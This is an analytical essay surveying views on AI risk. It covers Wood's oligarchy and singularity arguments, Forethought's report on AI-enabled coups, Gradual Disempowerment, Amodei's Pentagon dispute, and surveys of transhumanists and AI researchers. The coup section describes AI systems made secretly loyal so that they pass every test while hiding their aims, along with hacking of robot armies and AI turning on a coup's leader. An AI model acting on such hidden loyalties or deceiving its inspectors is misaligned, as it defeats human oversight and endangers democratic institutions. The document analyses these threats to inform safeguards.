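Like Bostrom, Wood did not expect a superintelligence to be kind merely because it was intelligent. Even a machine with good ethics might fail to protect people from its owner. Its makers might have deliberately made it unable to refuse orders, perhaps to guard against hackers, and a dictator would want that feature.

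Wood (2025), in *An audacious singularity analogy*, used "Catastrophic General Intelligence" for the worst case, in which a negative technological singularity leads to a situation that is "wildly unstable, dangerously opaque, and impossible to rein back". He contrasted it with Beneficial General Intelligence. The name fits an uncontrolled machine better than one that obeys a tyrant, a case Wood dealt with separately.

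In a December 2025 post about oligarchs on dw2, Wood distinguished two events. In an Economic Singularity, AGI does almost all jobs better than people, so most people have no economic value and depend on the few who own the machines. In a Technological Singularity, superintelligence makes all the key decisions, and even the oligarchs have no say in them. Wood thought people should act well before either event, because afterwards they would have no leverage.

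Wood considered the hope that several oligarchs would keep one another in check. AGI could produce more than enough for them and for everyone else. But each might fear an attack, especially if a new advance gave one of them a brief advantage, and so might strike first. They would spend on their own safety before other people's welfare. Wood stressed that they need not be bad people for this to happen, and he made the same argument about rival superintelligences.

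The parallel between an oligarch and a machine is useful but imperfect, because an oligarch may have poor relatives or enjoy being admired, and a machine may care about neither. If AGI makes food and medicine almost free, an oligarch could support millions of people at little cost to himself. But they would have no way to make him do so, and he could attach any conditions he liked.

Wood proposes pausing the race to AGI and building safer kinds of AI instead. In August 2025 he put the chance that the world would pause at about two-thirds, though one commenter put it at 1 per cent. The safer kinds would have no will or autonomy but could still help cure aging. He compared them to clean energy, which people adopt without sacrifice once it is cheaper than coal. He admitted that the line between safe and dangerous AI is hard to draw.

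A machine without a will of its own would make a Technological Singularity less likely, but it would do little to prevent rule by oligarchs, because it would serve whoever controlled it. Wood's proposal therefore depends on rules about who may control such a machine. Wood (2025), in *Choose coordination not chaos*, listed two political obstacles to these rules: people fear that global coordination would turn into a global dictatorship, and the largest technology companies can ignore half-hearted democratic attempts to steer them. He suggested starting with small agreements between countries and using reputation to reward good behaviour. Reputation would have little effect on a company that owned the only AGI, however, because its customers could not go elsewhere.

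Wood has also argued with other transhumanists about the size of the danger. In 2023 Max More listed eight conditions, including that the AI is deceptive and that it improves itself, and suggested that all of them must hold for a catastrophe. If each had an even chance and they were independent, the chance of all eight would be 0.4 per cent. Wood replied that AI could fail in several ways, so the probabilities should be added. If there were four independent routes to disaster, each with a 5 per cent chance, the chance of at least one would be about 18.5 per cent. Both calculations can be correct, because a single route may need several things to go wrong and there may still be many routes. Some routes may also not need all of More's conditions. A coup by an AI's owner, for example, doesn't require the AI to be uncontrollable or to have an alien morality, which are two of the eight.

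### How a few people could use AI to stage a coup

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar examined such a takeover in detail in Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025). They don't present themselves in it as transhumanists, and their argument concerns democracy more than the future of the species. Filan (2025) introduced Davidson in *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups* as a researcher who had studied how quickly AI might take off and, more recently, the threat of people using it to seize power. Finnveden also co-wrote *AGI and lock-in*, which considered how a regime might stay in power.

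More than 200 coups succeeded between 1950 and 2010, but very few were in mature democracies. Soldiers there are loyal to democratic institutions and expect other soldiers to be loyal too, so a general who ordered his troops to surround the parliament would probably be arrested. The report concerns AI that surpasses the best human experts at designing weapons, planning, persuading and hacking. Such AI would remove the need for those troops, and the report described three ways this could happen.

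The most obvious danger is an AI workforce loyal to one leader. According to the paper, AI would probably not obey leaders slavishly by default, because lawyers, journalists and engineers would press for systems that follow the law. But a head of state is often the formal commander of the armed forces and has a plausible reason to want military robots to obey him. Suppose their makers train the robots to follow both the law and the head of state, but never settle which comes first. If he then orders them to close the legislature and produces a legal opinion in his favour, they may comply. Human officers can also misread the law, but thousands of them are unlikely to misread it in the same way at the same time.

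Loyalty could also be hidden. In one scenario, the chief executive of an AI company replaces his engineers with AI systems that obey him, then orders them to make the next generation secretly loyal to him. That generation designs its successors in the same way, until armies and ministries are using systems that pass every test but will obey him when he gives instructions. Researchers have already trained models to hide their aims, but in 2025 the deception was basic and easy to discover. Training it also took so much technical work that somebody at a large company would have noticed, but automating the research would remove the employees who could notice.

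The authors accepted that better AI should also make hidden loyalties easier to detect, but pointed out that inspectors may have weaker AI than the company they are inspecting and may not be allowed to see how it trained its models.

Finally, a few people might have powerful AI that nobody else can use. Rising costs could reduce the number of leading companies, and governments might merge those that remain into a single secret project. Once AI does most AI research, a lead of a few months could become enormous. Managers inside the leading project would have good reasons to keep dangerous abilities from ordinary staff, but the chief executive or the president could demand access to them.

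The report estimates that an AI company in 2030 might afford to run between one and ten billion copies of a system as efficient as the human brain. Since the copies would work about five times as many hours as people do, they would equal 5 to 50 billion workers, compared with a human workforce of less than four billion. This estimate depends heavily on the assumption about efficiency. If the systems needed a thousand times as much computing as a brain, they would equal 5 to 50 million workers, still far more than any conspirator has had.

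Forethought's researchers then described how a coup might happen. Plotters could give orders to robots already loyal to them, openly or secretly. They could hack an army's robots, which would be easier if one AI had designed most of them and left the same flaws in each. Or a company with automated factories could quickly build an army of small drones, with no workers who might alert the police. A human army would also be vulnerable if most of its officers relied on the same AI adviser. A hacker could make it tell them all at once that the coup had already succeeded and that their colleagues supported it.

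A good reason to doubt these scenarios is that powerful people have rivals. The Astral Codex Ten blog post *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World* describes a possible world with several large AI companies, or many smaller owners of freely available AI. No group could then assemble a majority of the powerful to overthrow the government, just as no group can now. The government might also require every AI to obey it ahead of the company that made it, or own so many AIs that nobody would dare to attack.

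Forethought agreed that a single leading project would be much more dangerous than several. But a few battalions have been enough for a coup when the plotters could keep the rest of the army from intervening. The report recommends that armies buy AI from several independent companies, but how much this helps depends on how many of the robots a plotter needs. Suppose five companies each supply a fifth of an army's robots, and each company's robots have an independent 10 per cent chance of secretly serving the same plotter. If he needs three-fifths of the robots, he has less than a 1 per cent chance of having enough. If he needs only two-fifths, his chance is about 8 per cent, which is hardly better than the 10 per cent risk of relying on one supplier. The robots' loyalties would not be independent if all five companies used the same AI to design them.

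The other proposed safeguards include rules that forbid AI to help with a coup, inspections for hidden loyalties, and a requirement that several officials approve military commands. An ambitious president could try to abolish them. The authors replied that he could not change a supplier's contract or dismiss every official on his own. They also thought many people would seize power only if it were easy, so even a modest obstacle might stop them. Because nobody knows who will be in a position to take over, nearly everyone has a reason to want protection.

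This last argument gets weaker with time, because a leader who can see that he is ahead has much less reason to accept limits on himself. That is a reason to adopt the safeguards early.

Someone who seized power with AI might then lose it to the AI. A comment on *AI-enabled coups*, a LessWrong discussion of the report, argues that anyone who attempts such a coup would make it very easy for misaligned AI to seize power, because he would have to trust the machines with the operation and could not easily use people to keep them under control. Forethought likewise described a coup that succeeds only until the AI turns on the coup's leader. The two seizures of power would then follow the order of Wood's two singularities, with little time between them.

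### Losing power without a plot

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argued in *Gradual Disempowerment* that people could lose control through ordinary competition, even without a sudden leap in AI, a conspiracy among machines, or anyone trying to take control from them. They do not present themselves as transhumanists. They apply Drexler's 1986 argument about dependence to companies and culture as well as governments.

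The paper gives two reasons why the economy, the state and culture mostly give people much of what they want. People steer these systems deliberately when they vote, strike or choose what to buy. The systems also need human work and thought to function, which makes them serve people even when nobody is steering. Kulveit and colleagues thought this second influence was easy to overlook because it had never been absent.

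In their example, a customer can buy a cup of coffee because farmers, lorry drivers and baristas are paid to supply it, and because somebody pays her to work. In the United States, consumer spending is about 70 per cent of the economy, and workers have received about 60 per cent of national income for over a century. If AI replaced the workers, most of that money would go elsewhere, and companies would have less reason to make what people want.

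Earlier machines took over particular tasks, such as weaving or arithmetic, and people moved on to work machines could not do. AI might eventually do that work as well. A company that insisted on human supervision would then decide more slowly than its competitors and lose business to them. Companies can also copy an AI cheaply, while a human expert takes years to train, and employing people brings taxes and safety rules that do not apply to machines. Young people who expected this would have less reason to spend years learning a profession, and the resulting shortage of skilled people would make companies adopt AI sooner.

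Such a decline could feel like prosperity. Suppose people's income grows by 3 per cent a year while the whole economy, most of it run by AI systems for their own purposes, grows by 20 per cent. After thirty years people are almost two and a half times as rich, but their share of the economy has fallen from 100 per cent to about 1 per cent. Kulveit and colleagues called this relative disempowerment. People might not stay comfortable, because land and energy are limited. A family that was rich by today's standards could be unable to afford a house if data centres had driven up the price of land. Kulveit and colleagues called this absolute disempowerment.

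Like Drexler, this paper and Forethought's report warn about governments that no longer need their citizens' taxes, here because they can tax AI companies instead. The report compares the effect to the "resource curse" of countries whose rulers get their money from oil. The curse is not inevitable, since Norway became rich from oil and stayed democratic. But Norway was already a democracy when it found the oil, and it still needed its people as nurses, engineers and soldiers.

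People would presumably notice what was happening and might vote to stop it, but Kulveit and colleagues expected each system to weaken people's ability to defend themselves through the others. If voters wanted a law to protect jobs, companies that had grown rich by replacing workers could spend that wealth on lobbying and on changing public opinion, and the resulting policies would make them richer still. This is plausible, although companies have lost such contests before. Nineteenth-century factory owners were rich but still had to accept limits on child labour and working hours. However, their workers could strike, which would not be an option for voters whose labour nobody needed.

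A stronger objection is that people would own the machines. Companies pay their shareholders without requiring them to work. If every citizen held shares in AI companies, or the state distributed the profits, people could remain rich and in charge. *Gradual Disempowerment* mentions share ownership and a universal basic income, but mainly as ways for people to stay comfortable while losing influence.

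*Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment* (2024), an essay on a personal blog, answers this objection with the history of the feudal aristocracy. When the industrial revolution began, aristocrats controlled the political system and could pay for factories, railways and canals, but they still lost relative power. The essay concludes that owners of capital would find it extremely hard to keep long-term control when the economy itself is changing.

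The comparison supports the claim that property alone does not preserve power. But it is less frightening than the essay suggests, because many aristocrats who lost their influence to other people kept their houses and comfort for generations. A population that lost its influence to machines might be treated less gently. Aristocrats who did not understand railways could also hire a person who did and who was subject to the law, whereas shareholders whose AI managers make a million decisions an hour would have to trust other AIs to check them.

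*Why do we need social singularity* (2026) observes that the gradual scenarios all assume uninterrupted technological progress, which may not hold. Mass unemployment could cause riots, bank failures or the election of a government that shuts down data centres. If customers lost their incomes, the AI companies might have trouble paying for the next generation of machines. *Gradual Disempowerment* partly answers this last point, since AI-run companies might eventually trade mostly with one another. But in the early years they would still need human customers, and people would still have some power to interrupt them.

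In an August 2025 interview with Wilbin, David Duvenaud, a computer scientist and co-author of the paper, put the chance of "doom" by 2100 at 70 to 80 per cent. By "doom" he meant the destruction of much of what humanity values. He argued that this could happen even if every AI faithfully did what its operator wanted. The figure is his personal judgment and can't be derived from the paper, whose main argument contains no probabilities. His reasoning about alignment is sound as far as it goes. If one company uses a perfectly obedient AI to help it dismiss its staff, the next company must do the same or lose business.

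### Amodei's warning and his quarrel with the Pentagon

Unlike most people who give these warnings, Dario Amodei runs a company that builds advanced AI, Anthropic. He doesn't call himself a transhumanist, though in 2024 he wrote that AI might double the human lifespan. His long January 2026 essay on the dangers of AI, *The Adolescence of Technology*, devotes a large part to people who might use AI to seize or keep power.

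Amodei thought an autocrat with powerful AI would have four main tools. Swarms of armed drones could defeat armies and suppress protests. Surveillance systems could read and interpret everyone's communications, and studies have begun to show smaller-scale surveillance of this kind in China. Personalised propaganda could change people's opinions over months or years, and an AI strategist could advise the ruler on diplomacy and war.

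He was most worried about the Chinese Communist Party, because China is second only to the United States in AI and already has a surveillance state. He also worried about democratic governments, autocracies that host large data centres, and AI companies, including his own. He wanted to deny China advanced chips and give democracies the AI they need to defend themselves. In return, he thought democracies should never use AI for mass surveillance or mass propaganda against their own people, and should be very cautious with fully autonomous weapons.

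Amodei's plan to arm democracies with AI would protect them from foreign autocrats, but it would also give their own leaders the tools that Davidson and his co-authors feared. The limits would have to hold against a government that wanted to cross them. Within weeks, Amodei's own company was in a dispute over such limits.

In 2025, Anthropic won a contract with the US Department of Defense worth up to $200 million. The department wanted to use the company's AI for all lawful purposes, but Anthropic insisted on excluding mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. In a public statement on 26 February 2026, Amodei refused to drop these exceptions, even though the department had threatened to cancel the contract and take further measures. He argued that the law had not caught up with AI. The government can already buy records of people's movements and web browsing without a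 warrant, and AI could combine them into a detailed picture of anyone's life. He thought that AI was still too unreliable to control fully autonomous weapons, but did not rule out such weapons in the future.

The department's spokesman, Sean Parnell, had said that it had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which he called illegal, or in weapons that operate without human involvement. The department objected to letting a company dictate how the armed forces make operational decisions.

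On 27 February President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced that he would label the company a risk to the military supply chain. Anthropic sued in March, and later that month a federal judge in California temporarily blocked the government's measures. In April an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a related designation under a different law while it considered the case.

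Both sides said they opposed mass surveillance, but they disagreed about who should decide what counts as surveillance. If buying people's location records is legal, "all lawful purposes" allows an AI to analyse them, and Anthropic's exception would forbid something legal. The department also had a reasonable point, because voters can remove a president but not the head of a company. Someone who shares Wood's fear of oligarchs should hesitate before letting one decide what an elected government may do. An act of Congress would be a better safeguard than a contract or a promise.

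The dispute also tested one of Forethought's safeguards. The researchers had noted that governments cannot change a supplier's terms of service on their own. That proved true, but a government can punish the supplier and buy from another company. Having several suppliers makes a secret coup harder to organise, but it also lets a government choose the one that imposes the fewest restrictions, unless they all insist on the same terms.

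### The charge of neglecting present power

Some critics think such scenarios distract people from companies and governments that already have too much power. Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026), three researchers with ties to the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology, reviewed peer-reviewed papers on the existential risks of AI to identify the assumptions in them. They found 233 entries in two large databases and kept 81 after removing duplicates and papers that did not fit their criteria. At least two of the three researchers read each paper.

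Bareis and colleagues found that almost none of these papers discussed the political, economic or material conditions that AI depends on, such as investment, chips and server farms. Most described AI as an independent agent whose abilities simply keep growing. Many also gave exact-looking probabilities for events that nobody knows how to measure. In the view of Bareis and colleagues, this made the papers' writers seem more expert than they were. They also argued that alarming stories help the companies that sell AI, because a product that might end the world sounds very powerful, and that these stories leave politicians with less attention for the monopolies of large technology companies or for police who use AI against vulnerable groups.

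The review found a few exceptions. One paper pointed out that limited resources and the laws of physics would eventually constrain progress in AI. Another compared an uncontrollable AI to the corporate economy, a machine that already manipulates people to earn a return on capital.

The authors acknowledged that critics seem to publish mostly in places the two databases do not cover. Their search terms, which included "human extinction" and "rogue AI", were also likely to find papers about machines and miss papers about dictators. The authors blamed the ties between Peter Thiel, the investor Marc Andreessen and Vice President JD Vance for moving the fear of existential risk to the centre of American policy. This is hard to reconcile with Thiel's lectures, in which he says that people who talk constantly about existential risk prepare the way for a tyrant.

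The search took place on 27 September 2024, so it could not have included *AI-Enabled Coups*, *Gradual Disempowerment* or Amodei's essay. These works address part of the criticism. *AI-Enabled Coups* is largely about who owns and commands AI, and notes that by April 2025 only three companies had ever led a well-known test of scientific knowledge. *Gradual Disempowerment* explains how companies might turn wealth into political influence. Wood criticizes the power of large technology companies in almost the same terms as Bareis and colleagues, and he has suggested that governments could impose limits through the few firms that supply advanced chips.

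They are less convincing on material constraints. Billions of AI workers would need chips, power stations and investors, and any of these could run short. Forethought considers what training and data centres might cost, but mainly as a reason to expect fewer companies rather than slower progress. Bareis and colleagues advise readers to ask whether an author benefits from drawing attention to AI. Amodei plainly does, which is a reason to check his claims, but the dispute with the Pentagon also cost his company government business.

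These works contain little about people whom governments and companies are already harming with AI, though their recommendations could help some of those people. If Congress prohibited agencies from buying location records without a warrant, the police could not use those records against a protester today, and a future president with much better AI would have less data to give it. If that president wanted the law repealed, he would have to ask Congress publicly.

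## How common the fear is, according to surveys from 2003 to 2026

Prominent writers such as Bostrom, Wood and Yudkowsky may hold very different views from their readers. In 2009 the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET), a think tank that Bostrom founded with the sociologist James Hughes, polled its readers on some bold predictions. While voting was still under way, fewer than one in ten said that the uploading of human minds was "bound to happen". IEET's *Promoting Principles, Not Predictions* notes that anyone who followed popular transhumanist blogs might have thought everyone believed such predictions. The blogs could be just as misleading about how many transhumanists fear advanced AI.

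### What transhumanists told their own organisations

The World Transhumanist Association, which later became Humanity+, surveyed its members three times between 2003 and 2007. *The Compatibility of Religious and Transhumanist Views* (Hughes, 2007) reports on the first two, which drew more than 1,100 replies. It lists the statements that members agreed on most, partly to find ten that people could use to check whether they were transhumanists. Ninety-two per cent thought it would be good if people could become many times more intelligent, and 80 per cent thought the same about living for hundreds of years or longer. Ninety-four per cent thought people are more likely to benefit from new technology by being open to it than by trying to ban it.

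None of the ten statements concerns hostile machines or tyranny, but the list covers only what members agreed on. If half of them had feared superintelligence and half had not, the question would have been left out. People can also oppose bans and still be afraid. Kurzweil, for example, opposed broad bans but gave a chapter of his book to the dangers.

*Transhumanists as Nihilists* (Reynolds, 2008) reported that almost a third of respondents to the third survey, in 2007, expected emerging technologies to cause "an abrupt, cataclysmic, worldwide social change by 2040". Only 46 per cent believed that humans and posthumans could coexist in one society and polity. Reynolds, who wrote for an organisation critical of human enhancement, concluded that a large minority were happy to promote technologies they expected to do great harm. He did not say how many people had answered.

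His reading is possible, but "cataclysmic" is a poor word for a questionnaire because some members may have taken it to mean disastrous and others only sudden and sweeping. An admirer of Kurzweil could have agreed in the second sense without fearing the outcome. The other result is ambiguous too, because some of the 54 per cent who did not expect coexistence may have had no opinion.

IEET's own polls have the same problem. In *Tech Pace Fast, Opposition Uncertain* (2010), readers chose among four futures that differed in how fast technology advanced and how strong the opposition to transhumanism was. They were therefore judging a threat to the movement rather than a threat from the technology it favours.

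Three years later, *Transhumanism, Technoprogressivism and Singularitarianism* (Hughes, 2013) reported readers' answers to the "cataclysmic" statement with the date moved to 2050. Of those who supported singularitarianism, 52 per cent agreed with the statement, as did 31 per cent of the rest. Slightly under half of the readers supported singularitarianism, so roughly two in five agreed overall. Hughes did not say how many people responded, and he was not sure what the supporters meant by a Singularity. He noted that some of them were certain every Singularity except their preferred one would be disastrous.

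All of IEET's constituencies wanted it to give more priority to reducing global catastrophic risks. This result is better evidence of worry than the answers to the "cataclysmic" question, though some readers may have been thinking of pandemics or climate change. Hughes left open which remedies they should support. He asked, for example, about off-switches for the internet, which might let people contain a dangerous AI but would also help governments such as China's repress their citizens.

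In July 2012 the writer Hank Pellissier ran a much broader poll, funded by the transhumanist organisation Terasem Movement. It had 49 questions, and 818 people answered within nine days. *Transhumanists* (Pellissier, 2012) gives their predictions for the next 50 to 100 years. Of the respondents, 56.5 per cent predicted accelerating progress followed by a Singularity, 25.8 per cent predicted slow progress and 14.3 per cent predicted expansion into space. Only 3.7 per cent, or about 30 people, predicted extinction.

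This suggests that very few transhumanists thought extinction was the most likely outcome. But someone who saw a 20 per cent chance of extinction and a 60 per cent chance of a Singularity would have chosen the Singularity, even if they feared extinction. That answer also covered both good and bad Singularities, so a respondent who expected a machine-run police state would have had to choose the same answer as an optimist like Kurzweil.

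The answers about government are also hard to interpret. Ending oppressive governments was a top ambition for 68.4 per cent, almost as many as the 72.3 per cent who named immortality. When Pellissier asked about the world's government in 100 years, 41.8 per cent predicted a single world government, but the question did not cover whether they would welcome it. One reader took the result as expert advice to make world government a priority. Caplan, who considered world government the main route to permanent totalitarianism, might have taken it as a warning. In addition, 22.8 per cent wanted "100% transparency", but the question did not distinguish open government from surveillance of citizens, which is the difference between Brin's two cities.

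LessWrong, an online community that grew up around Yudkowsky's writing, ran larger surveys. Its members overlap with transhumanists, though not all of them use the label. In the early 2010s, more than a thousand people a year answered a question about which disaster was most likely to kill over 90 per cent of humanity before 2100. More chose an engineered pandemic than hostile AI, even though warnings about AI had drawn many of them to the site. Respondents picked only the disaster they thought most likely, so the results don't show how likely they thought each one was. The question also excluded any tyranny that would not kill that many people.

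### Whether it matters who builds the machine

*How Long Until Human-Level AI?* (2011), by Baum, Goertzel and Goertzel, reported a survey of 21 people at a 2009 conference on artificial general intelligence (AGI). The respondents estimated how likely a very bad outcome would be if the first AGI were built by an open-source project, the US military or a company seeking profit. Most gave different estimates for different builders, but they disagreed about which was the most dangerous. Several worried more about the AGI itself, and others about people who might misuse it.

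The survey had 21 respondents, so one different answer would change a result by nearly five percentage points. That sample is too small to show how common either fear was, but the responses show that people close to the work already had both fears and that some thought it mattered a great deal who built the AI.

In *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, Müller and Bostrom (2016) asked four groups of experts a similar question about outcomes in 2012 and 2013, but without specifying who would build the AI. The 170 who answered divided 100 per cent among five possible long-run effects of high-level machine intelligence, from extremely good to extremely bad. On average, they gave about 31 per cent to the two bad outcomes combined. People who had attended conferences on artificial general intelligence gave 24 per cent to "extremely bad" (existential catastrophe), while respondents from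 a list of the 100 most cited AI researchers gave it 8 per cent.

The conference group was probably the closest of the four to transhumanism, and it was the most afraid of catastrophe. It also thought an extremely good outcome was more likely than the most-cited researchers did. This fits the idea that enthusiasm and fear both come from expecting the technology to be powerful, but only 29 of the hundred most-cited researchers replied.

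### What AI researchers worry about

Since 2016, the organisation AI Impacts has surveyed researchers who publish at leading AI venues. These researchers are not necessarily transhumanists, so their answers serve as a comparison. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reported the views of 2,778 researchers surveyed in autumn 2023. About 68 per cent thought that good outcomes from superhuman AI were more likely than bad ones. Of these optimists, 48 per cent, or about a third of all respondents, still gave at least a 5 per cent chance to an extremely bad outcome such as human extinction.

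Grace and colleagues also listed developments that AI might cause in the next thirty years and asked how much concern each deserved. Seventy-three per cent chose "substantial" or "extreme" for authoritarian rulers using AI to control their populations. AI Impacts asked again in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026, in AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. The Hungarian article Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) gives these shares for substantial or extreme concern:

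| Development in the next thirty years | Share of researchers |
|---|---|
| AI makes it easier to spread false information, such as deepfakes | 83% |
| AI manipulates public opinion on a large scale | 77% |
| Dangerous groups obtain powerful tools, such as engineered viruses | 69–72% |
| Authoritarian regimes use AI to control their people | 69–72% |
| Inequality grows | 69–72% |
| A powerful AI has badly set goals | 46% |
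| AI causes a catastrophe | 43% |

By this measure, far more researchers worry about a dictator with AI than about an AI with the wrong goals. But a dictator can use AI to control his people for a few years and then fall, so respondents might have been thinking of the software that police used in Xinjiang rather than a regime that nobody could ever remove. People may also worry more about a nearly certain harm than about a far worse but unlikely one.

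In the same survey, researchers estimated the chance that future AI would cause human extinction or a "similarly permanent and severe" loss of human power. The median answer was 10 per cent, up from 5 per cent in 2023. A small shift in opinion could have caused this doubling, because most people answer such questions in round numbers and the median can jump from one to the next. Portfolio reports that when AI Impacts pooled three versions of the question, 51 per cent of 1,489 respondents gave at least 10 per cent. If two in every hundred had answered 5 instead, the median would have been below 10. The mean rose only from 16.2 to 18.3 per cent.

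The researchers did not agree on what to do about it. When asked which global pace of development would make them most optimistic about the next five years, 34 per cent chose faster, 34 per cent chose slower and 29 per cent chose the current pace. Portfolio also mentions a separate study of more than 4,000 AI researchers, in which only 3 per cent named existential risk as their main concern when they could answer in their own words. Someone who sees a 10 per cent chance of extinction may still be more concerned about another risk, such as deepfakes.

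The results of a smaller, more recent survey are broadly consistent with the table. In October 2026 the publication Cybernews asked 103 researchers about AI's long-term effect on humanity. According to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, 48.5 per cent expected it to be good and 29.1 per cent bad. Most of the researchers thought the greatest risks came from how people might use AI and from its spread through society.

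### Who answers, and what the question combines

Survey results can depend heavily on who is asked. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that, before an event on the subject at Harvard University, attendees gave a median answer of about 50 per cent to a question adapted from AI Impacts' 2023 survey of researchers. The researchers' median had been 5 per cent. The wording differed slightly and two years had passed, but much of the gap probably arose because people who attend such an event are already worried.

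Interviews are even more selective than surveys. In 2026 the non-profit Palisade Research published interviews with twelve current and former employees of leading AI companies. One of them, Geoffrey Irving, put the chance of human extinction at about 50%. SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* notes that Palisade found the interviewees through its own contacts and that, as Palisade acknowledged, members of safety teams were overrepresented.

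AI Impacts avoids this problem by inviting everyone it can find who has published at certain venues, but most of them do not reply. It sent 19,874 invitations for the fourth survey and received 2,052 responses, or about 10 per cent. If half of those who replied saw at least a 10 per cent chance of the worst outcomes, but only a fifth of the others would have, the true share among everyone invited would be 23 per cent. A reader of Grace's *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (2024) objected that researchers who are not worried about AI might never have opened the survey in the previous round, which had a response rate of 15 per cent.

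Katja Grace, who leads the surveys, argues in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that people underrate the method because of misunderstandings. For the 2023 round, she and her colleagues tried to reduce selection bias by revealing little about the questions before people agreed to take part. The sample may also miss some of the people who know most about advanced systems, since the leading AI companies now publish less at the venues AI Impacts uses to find participants.

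The polls of transhumanists are weaker still, because there is no list of all transhumanists to sample from. Pellissier relied on well-connected friends to publicise his poll, one of whom told his 2,798 Facebook friends and thousands of followers elsewhere. An editor who was also asked to publicise it declined, partly because she doubted its methods. Ninety per cent of the respondents were male and 55 per cent were under 30. Membership surveys could also understate fear, because transhumanists who come to dread the Singularity may let their membership lapse and so not be surveyed.

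The question about extinction would be hard to interpret even with a perfect sample, because it combines extinction with a permanent loss of power by "the human species". If one immortal dictator ruled everyone else forever, some respondents might count this because most people would have lost all power, while others might not because a human would still be in charge. Two researchers who both answer 10 per cent could therefore fear different outcomes, one that a machine will take control and the other that a human dictator will.

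### How many is "many"

These results support the claim that many transhumanists fear a bad Singularity only if "many" means a sizeable minority who take the possibility seriously. Almost a third of the association's respondents expected "cataclysmic" change, and IEET's readers wanted more work on catastrophic risks. The surveys don't show that most transhumanists expect disaster, and Pellissier's poll suggests that very few expected extinction.

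The evidence is weakest on tyranny. Transhumanists have told pollsters that they want to end oppressive governments, but none of these results shows how likely they think AI is to make such a government permanent. The AI researchers' figure of 69 to 72 per cent is not a safe substitute, because it comes from a different group and includes regimes that might not last.

There is also no good reason to think that transhumanists are unusually fearful. In a Politico poll of 2,064 American adults in September 2026, 17 per cent thought AI would almost certainly destroy humanity and another 20 per cent saw a significant risk, according to TheBlaze's *Poll* (2026). The poll began the day after Amodei called for slower AI development, which may have raised the figures. But *Do as I Say, Not as You Do* (2026) also found that only 10 per cent of the public took a favourable view of AI's long-term impact,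 compared with 33 per cent of people who work with it. The polls of transhumanists date from 2013 or earlier, before most people had used a chatbot that could hold a conversation, and transhumanists may have become more or less fearful since then.

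## Kurzweil's optimism and its critics compared, 2024 to 2026

In *The Singularity is Nearer* (2024), Kurzweil still expects AI to match human intelligence by 2029 and the Singularity to arrive around 2045, his two best-known predictions. In a review of the book, *An AI visionary looks forward to the best of all possible worlds*, Honigmann (2024) observed that people thought Kurzweil wildly over-optimistic twenty years ago, but that he now looks conservative beside much of Silicon Valley. Honigmann found Kurzweil's views on politics much less convincing.

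### How his dates compare with other forecasts

Kurzweil's prediction for 2029 refers to a strict version of the Turing test, in which an AI must converse by text so well that people can't tell it from a human. He has a bet with the software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor on this test. A machine that could pass would have to hide some of its abilities, because nobody would mistake it for a person if it solved every mathematical problem instantly. Kurzweil therefore expects AI to be far better than the best people in most fields by the time it passes.

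Kurzweil has kept his 2029 date for human-level AI but grown more confident in it. In a 2024 interview with the radio programme Science Friday, he said that AI would probably reach that level before 2029, and noted that Elon Musk expected it within two years. In April 2026 he told a conference in San Francisco that human-level AI would certainly exist by 2029 at the latest, according to a Korean newspaper article, *2032년 이후 노화로 죽지 않는 시대 온다…AI로 수명 되돌려* (이, 2026).

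Other forecasters disagree widely. In July 2026, people on the forecasting website Metaculus expected the first general AI system in October 2032. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a median expert forecast of 2050, assuming general AI arrives this century. The institute's definition required AI to outperform nine out of ten professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. Definitions explain part of the gap, since an AI might pass a conversation test without being able to do an architect's whole job. They don't explain all of it, because Kurzweil has also claimed that by 2029 AI will do everything any human can.

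Kurzweil's evidence on computing is still strong. He calculates that a dollar now buys about 11,200 times as much computing power as in 2005, after inflation, which fits his estimate that it doubles about every sixteen months. Honigmann's figures imply a gain of about 4,000 times, or a doubling roughly every eighteen months. Either rate would be exponential. But the formula Kurzweil published in 2001 predicted that the doubling time would keep shrinking. It implied a gain of roughly 300,000 times between 2005 and 2023, about thirty times what he now reports.

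Kurzweil still dates the Singularity to 2045, but he now predicts a smaller increase in intelligence by then. *Machines of Loving Grace* quotes his earlier claim that people will multiply their intelligence a billionfold, while his new book puts the increase in the millions. At one doubling every sixteen months, that thousandfold difference equals about thirteen years of growth. Kurzweil may be measuring different things, but the change supports AI Impacts' criticism that the year depends on a guess about how much computing it would take to transform human life.

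Kurzweil has been less reliable about medicine. In 2009 he claimed that by 2024 technology could rejuvenate him to a biological age of forty, which did not happen. He also forecasts "longevity escape velocity", the point at which medical progress adds at least a year to people's remaining lives for every year that passes. At a festival in 2024 he expected diligent people to reach it by 2029. Nautilus' *Ray Kurzweil Still Lives in Utopia* (2024) gives the book's date as 2030, and MIT News reported that in October 2025 he said "roughly 2032", three years later than he had predicted at the festival less than two years before. By his own account, people now gain only four months for each year they live, so medical progress would have to triple its pace by 2032.

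### What Kurzweil says about danger

Kurzweil writes in the book's introduction that if people fail to meet the scientific, ethical, social and political challenges of these technologies, "our very survival is in question". A later chapter, called "Peril", deals with nuclear weapons, synthetic biology, nanotechnology and AI. According to a review from the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, he divides the risks of superintelligent AI into three kinds:

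- **Misuse:** the AI does what its operators want, but they want to harm other people.
- **Outer misalignment:** its makers mean well but give it instructions that do not express what they really want.
- **Inner misalignment:** the AI learns methods of reaching its goal that lead to undesirable behaviour.

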